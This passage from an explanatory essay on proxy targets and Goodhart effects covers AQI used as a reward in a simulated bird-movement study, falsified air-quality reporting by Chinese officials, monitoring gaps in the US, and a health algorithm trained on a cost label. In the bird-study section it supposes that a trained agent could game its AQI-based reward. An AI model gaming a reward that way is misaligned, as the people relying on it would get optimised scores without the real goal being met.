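One recent study does use the AQI as a reward. Mangal, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *World-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Pollution-Aware Bird Movement Modeling*, divided India into a grid of 109 by 108 cells, each about 30 km across, and gave each land cell an AQI value. More than 400 simulated birds started from places where people had recorded bird calls. At each step, a bird could move one cell north, south, east or west, and the basic reward was

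R = −AQI

for the cell it entered. The birds can choose cleaner air but can't change it, because the AQI map stays fixed. This makes them less powerful than a controller that restricts traffic, though they still determine their own exposure.

A second reward rule in the paper gives a bird 7 points for entering a cell whose AQI is between 25% and 140% of that bird's reference value, and deducts 5 points otherwise. A bird with a reference value of 100 would gain 7 points in a cell with an AQI of 140 and lose 5 in a cell with an AQI of 20. Mangal and colleagues point out that this rule favours familiar conditions over clean ones, and that a high reward doesn't show that a bird was exposed to less pollution. The reported rewards seem to depend on this rule, since their total peaks at 722 and a sum of negative AQI values could never be positive.

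Like the AQI controller described at the start, a bird could raise even the simple reward by moving to a cell with slightly less ozone but far more PM2.5. According to the paper, fine particles can cause breathing problems in birds, while ozone can reduce their flight endurance. The AQI compares the two pollutants using breakpoints that EPA set for people, and the reward doesn't correct for that. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't calibrated the AQI to any bird species, and they treat the preference for cleaner cells as an assumption.

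The map loses further information because the AQI of a cell is the average over up to 100 smaller squares. A cell with an AQI of 100 throughout gets the same value as one that is half at 50 and half at 150.

The paper doesn't report that any simulated bird exploited the reward, and its measurements couldn't show whether one did. They cover the total reward, its change from step to step, the reward per step, the variety of actions and the distance travelled. To check for a Goodhart effect, a researcher would need to add up each bird's exposure to ozone and to PM2.5 along its path, using a concentration map for each pollutant. If training on negative AQI lowered the average AQI along the paths while exposure to one of the pollutants rose, the reward would not have reflected that trade-off.

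## Observed cases in pollution control and health care

In a simulator, researchers can calculate the goal because they programmed it. To find a Goodhart effect in the real world, they need a second measurement that the optimiser didn't control. Studies of city officials judged by an air quality index have usually used satellite readings, and a study of a hospital algorithm trained on medical costs used the patients' health records.

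### Blue-sky days in China

In June 2000, China's environment ministry began publishing a daily Air Pollution Index (API) for large cities. Like the AQI, it was the highest of several sub-indices, but these covered only PM10, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide. A day counted as a "blue sky day" if its API was 100 or less, which allowed up to 150 µg/m3 of PM10.

The central government then judged cities by their number of blue-sky days. From 2003, a city needed them on 80% of the days in a year to qualify as a "national environmental protection model city", and from 2007 on 85%. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, describe a second scheme, an annual assessment of cities. From 2006 to 2010, a share p of blue-sky days between 30% and 85% earned a city

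20 × (p − 30%) / 55%

points for air quality. One more blue-sky day a year was therefore worth a tenth of a point. A city could earn it by lowering one day's API from 101 to 100, but it earned nothing by lowering the API from 300 to 101. Environmental results affected officials' chances of promotion, and the cities' own environmental offices reported the data.

The number of days below a pollution threshold can rise while the air on those days gets worse. Beijing reported 274 blue-sky days in 2008 and 285 in 2009. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2012) reports that the average API on blue-sky days rose from 66 in 2008 to 71 in 2009, though its 2009 data end in October.

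Steven Andrews, an environmental consultant, questioned Beijing's figures in 2008. He concluded that nine years of reported improvement came from irregularities in monitoring and reporting, but Beijing officials denied it, according to Time. In a later article for Dialogue Earth, Andrews wrote that the city had shut down its two most polluted stations in 2006 and had begun monitoring outside the sixth ring road in 2008. He estimated that Beijing would have had about 71 fewer blue-sky days in 2010 than the 286 it reported without these changes. A Beijing official denied that the city had dropped its two most polluted stations, according to Dialogue Earth's *Battle of the blue skies*, and Andrews pointed to official archives that showed seven stations in use from 1998 to 2005. Growing cities have honest reasons to add stations, but changing the station list can lower the index even when every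 reading is accurate and the air is the same.

### A gap in the histogram

Andrews also noticed that Beijing reported far more days with an API of 96 to 100 than of 101 to 105. Chen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in data from 37 cities for 2000 to 2009. They found 1,367 days with an API of 99, 1,005 with 100 and only 509 with 101.

The test they used fits a smooth curve to the histogram on each side of the threshold and compares the heights of the two curves where they meet it. If f− is the height just below 100 and f+ the height just above, the gap is

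θ = ln f+ − ln f−

If cities report honestly, θ should be close to zero, because wind, rain and humidity change pollution too much for a city to aim for 100 and reliably avoid 101.

| Data | θ | Height just above 100, as a share of the height just below |
|---|---|---|
| All cities, 2000–2009 | −0.776 | 46% |
| 2000–2002 | −0.409 | 66% |
| 2003–2006 | −0.958 | 38% |
| 2007–2009 | −0.889 | 41% |
| Model cities, from the year before the award | −1.568 | 21% |
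| All other data | −0.536 | 59% |

The gap widened after 2003, when the 80% rule took effect, and it was largest in model cities. It also existed before 2003, so the rule can't have caused all of it.

Chen and colleagues measured the pressure on each city at the end of September as the share of the remaining days that had to be blue-sky days for the city to reach its target. In the year a city won the award, it was 6.2 percentage points more likely to report PM10 just below the threshold at a pressure of 60% than at 10%. Cities normally reported such values on 5.9% of days. At the higher pressure, the city was also 3.0 points less likely to report PM10 just above the threshold. That second estimate can't be exactly right, because cities normally reported such values on only 2.3% of days, but its direction fits deliberate under-reporting.

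The index formula could produce a gap without any cheating. The number of days per index point depends on how much pollution one index point covers:

days per index point = days per µg/m3 × µg/m3 per index point

For sulphur dioxide, one API point covered 2 µg/m3 below 100 and about three times as much above it, so the number of days per point would jump upward at 100 even in unmanipulated data. For PM10, a point covered 2 µg/m3 on both sides of 100, so unmanipulated data should have no jump there. But the width of a PM10 point doubled from 1 to 2 µg/m3 at 50, which may explain why the cities reported 1,408 days with an API of 50 and 2,034 with 51.

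Ghanem and Zhang avoided this problem by testing the concentrations themselves, using confidential government records for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. In 61 cities, 55% of those tested, the PM10 histogram dropped significantly at 150 µg/m3. Chance alone should produce such a result in about 5% of cities. They found no such pattern for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day counted. They also compared similar cities under similar weather and found that suspicious reporting was more likely on clear days with little wind, when residents would be less likely to notice.

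Another possible explanation is that cities actually cleaned the air when they were close to the limit. Some closed factories or required better fuel towards the end of the year. Such measures would produce more days below 100 but not a sharp drop at 101, because nobody can control a city's air to within 1 or 2 µg/m3. Chen and colleagues also found no matching jump in satellite measurements of airborne particles. The evidence for manipulation is strong but indirect, and Ghanem and Zhang call it suggestive.

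The API still correlated with visibility and the satellite measurements, so most of the reported variation was probably real.

### What automated monitoring revealed

The histogram test can't detect a city that subtracts the same amount from every reading, because that shifts the whole curve without creating a discontinuity. China's switch to automated monitoring made it possible to look for such a shift. From 2012, the government replaced the API with an index that also covers PM2.5, ozone and carbon monoxide, and stations began sending their readings to the central government in real time. The instruments and methods for measuring PM10 stayed the same.

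*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings just before and just after the switch to automated monitoring at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 µg/m3, or 35% of the average level after automation. That increase equals 17 or 18 points on the old API between 50 and 200, far more than a city would need to lower its score from 103 to 99.

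Neither satellite measurements nor readings from US consulates in five Chinese cities jumped at the switch, and the weather didn't change abruptly. A city could have hidden past under-reporting by choosing to automate just as pollution was falling for the season, so the team separately examined 84 cities that switched exactly on the government's deadline and found a larger jump, of 57 µg/m3. The old rules required only 12 hours of PM10 data a day, so an office could leave out the worst hours. The new rules required 20, but the team found that this change alone couldn't produce the jump.

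The jump varied greatly between cities. Of the 74 cities the team could analyse individually, 33 had a statistically significant increase, and 12 had an increase of more than 75 µg/m3. After automation, PM10 readings no longer bunched at the official limits.

The two methods give different answers about which cities under-reported most. Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities, while Ghanem and Zhang found stronger signs of it in richer ones. But the jump at automation shows how much too low a city's readings were overall, while the histogram test shows how confident we can be that a city avoided values just above the limit.

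Data tampering continued after monitoring was automated. In early 2017, the environment ministry inspected 8,500 businesses in northern China and found that more than 3,100 had altered data from automatic monitors on their own emissions, according to Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017). Officials also interfered with the air around city monitors, for example by spraying water near them. In Xi'an, they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes removed it when readings became implausibly low.

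In 2016, the ministry handed the city stations to six private firms that it chose and paid. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then became 16.6 percentage points more likely, from a base of 12.5%, to give other contracts to the firm that ran their monitors. After a city signed such a contract, reported pollution fell but satellite estimates didn't. The effect on contracts came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. A rough calculation in the paper suggests that these deals cancelled 65% to 130% of what the reform had achieved in the cities that made them. This estimate is less secure than the jump at automation, because the cities that signed contracts weren't a random sample and were more polluted to begin with.

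These are all cases of the adversarial mechanism, since officials were trying to look good on the index. A forecasting model has no such motive, but it can learn from the data they produced. A model trained on Chinese records from before automation would have learned values that were too low, and its test scores would still have looked fine as long as the test data came from the same offices. Training on concentrations instead of the API wouldn't have fixed this, because the false values were already in the concentration records, so the developer would have needed an independent measurement.

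Greenstone and colleagues used such a measurement to correct the reported PM10 figures. They trained a neural network on data collected after automation to estimate PM10 from satellite readings and the weather, then applied it to the earlier period. The corrected average was 24.4 µg/m3, or 29%, higher than the reported one. The correction assumes that the relation between satellite readings and PM10 on the ground was the same in both periods.

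### Monitored and unmonitored days in the United States

An index can mislead even if every reading is accurate. Many US particle monitors run only one day in six to save money. EPA estimated that a monitor cost about $21,000 a year to run on this schedule and $41,000 to run daily. EPA publishes the schedule in advance, so anyone can find out which days will count towards the legal limits.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites monitored once every six days. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so there are few other explanations for the difference. Zou found no gap at sites with daily monitoring, nor at sites that followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants that have no legal limit. At 490 sites where the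 monitor was eventually removed, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored. The gap therefore came from holding pollution down on those days, not from shifting it to others.

The gap was larger when a county risked exceeding the annual PM2.5 limit, which was 15 µg/m3 at the time. It exceeded 7% when the county's average in the previous month had been above that level, and it was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. If PM2.5 on the ground changed in the same proportion as the satellite reading, a gap of 7% would mean that a measured average of 15.0 µg/m3 corresponded to a true average of 15.9. With a gap of 1.6%, the measured average would be only about 1.3% too low.

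It is less clear who was responsible for the gap, because the satellite data can't identify any agreements behind it. A single factory usually doesn't know last month's readings and can't clean a county's air by itself. Local governments know the readings and can issue action-day warnings. Zou found that these warnings were about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day, but this accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings. Large gaps were more likely in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and so can adjust their output.

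Some US agencies may also switch off monitors when they expect bad air. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 monitors and found clusters with suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. These missing days could harm a forecaster more than an average that is 1% too low. If agencies leave out the most polluted days, the model has fewer examples of the days it most needs to learn, and the same gaps in the test data hide its errors.

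### Fewer particles, more ozone

The API left out some of the most harmful pollutants. Physics Today's *China’s air quality is deteriorating* reports that an environment ministry official admitted that ozone and especially PM2.5, neither of which the API included, were worsening visibility in eastern cities. A city could therefore improve its API honestly while its air became more harmful in other ways.

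After 2013, China cut particle pollution sharply, and ozone rose. Li, Jacob and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic Drivers of 2013–2017 Trends in Summer Surface Ozone in China*, found that, with the effect of weather removed, summer ozone in the large city clusters of eastern China increased by 1 to 3 ppb a year. PM2.5 in the North China Plain fell by about 40% over the same period. Both trends were visible in data from the official monitors.

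Their explanation begins with how ozone forms. Sunlight breaks down organic vapours from traffic, solvents and industry, which produces short-lived molecules called hydroperoxy radicals (HO2). These react with nitric oxide (NO) to form nitrogen dioxide (NO2), which sunlight then splits, and the freed oxygen atom joins an oxygen molecule to make ozone:

HO2 + NO → OH + NO2

NO2 + sunlight → NO + O

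O + O2 → O3

Particles absorb some of the HO2 in the air, so cutting particles leaves more HO2 to make ozone. In the model, this was an important cause of the ozone increase in the North China Plain. China had also cut nitrogen oxides but had hardly reduced organic vapours. In many city centres that combination raises ozone too, because nitrogen oxides there remove both ozone and the radicals that produce it.

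Other researchers dispute how much the particles matter. The effect depends on the probability that an HO2 molecule sticks to a particle it hits. Li and colleagues assumed 0.2. Tan, Hofzumahaus and colleagues (2020) measured radicals at a rural site in the North China Plain and estimated about 0.08 ± 0.13, which is consistent with both zero and 0.2. A global modelling study by Ivatt, Evans and Lewis (2022) again found that particles lower ozone in parts of China and India. Hot summers and the cuts in nitrogen oxides also contributed to the rise in ozone, and the share due to each cause remains uncertain.

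The ozone increase was a side effect rather than gaming, since nobody had to falsify a reading or plan the outcome, and the fall in particles was real. The increase is an example of the causal mechanism, because a policy aimed at one pollutant changed another through chemistry. The overall outcome may not count as a failure, since the health benefit of 40% less PM2.5 was probably much larger than the harm from the added ozone. The officials' mistake was to set firm targets for particles and pay less attention to organic vapours.

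This case is relevant to an honest forecaster because ozone replaced particles as the pollutant that set the index on many summer days. A model trained on the AQI from the earlier years would have received few corrections to its ozone forecasts, and would then have had to rely on them. A model trained on concentrations would have had ozone readings for every day, although it too would have learned a relation between particles and ozone that later changed.

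### Medical cost as a label for health need

In the air pollution cases, people responded to a target. A well-known case from US health care is closer to a forecaster's situation, because a developer trained a model on the wrong label and nobody tried to manipulate the model.

Many US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. They chose these patients using a commercial algorithm that predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the algorithm's scores for about 50,000 Black and White patients at one large hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm didn't use race as an input.

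The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But among patients scoring at the 97th percentile, the level at which the hospital automatically considered them for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients with the same number of illnesses cost about $1,800 less a year, partly because they had less access to care. A correct prediction of their costs therefore understated their need. Selecting patients so that the two groups were equally sick at the threshold would have raised the Black share of those chosen from 17.7% to an estimated 46.5%.

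They then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the label. The next table shows what the 3% of patients with the highest predictions accounted for under each model. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays that better care might have prevented.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
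|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the quantity it was trained to predict. Compared with the model trained on cost, the model trained on illness found about 40% more of the chronic conditions and nearly twice as many Black patients, but captured about a quarter less of the total cost. The cost label therefore suits an insurer that cares only about spending, but not a programme meant to reach the sickest patients.

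The developer of the algorithm repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

A count of diagnosed illnesses is itself a proxy for health, since patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses. This would tend to hide illness among Black patients, so the true gap may have been larger. Black patients also had worse laboratory results and blood pressure readings at the same score. These measures depend less on a doctor's judgement, but they are still missing for patients who were not tested.

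This case is the closest of these to AQI forecasting, because the damage came from the label and would have remained even with unlimited data and a perfect model. But a published formula converts concentrations to the AQI, so a developer can work out in advance what the index leaves out. No formula connects illness to cost, and their relationship depends on insurance, distance and how doctors treat patients. The researchers could find the error only by comparing the scores with a second measure of health.

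The algorithm is an older tool, but later guidance and rules address the same problem. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), which Obermeyer and other researchers wrote for health organisations, recommends writing down what an algorithm should ideally predict and what it actually predicts, then checking the difference for each group of patients. In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule against discrimination by tools that support decisions about patients. From May 1, 2025, the rule required hospitals and other providers that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. That search would have missed the 2019 algorithm, because race was not among its inputs. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still have applied, but a hospital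 would have had to compare the algorithm's scores with patients' actual health to notice the problem.
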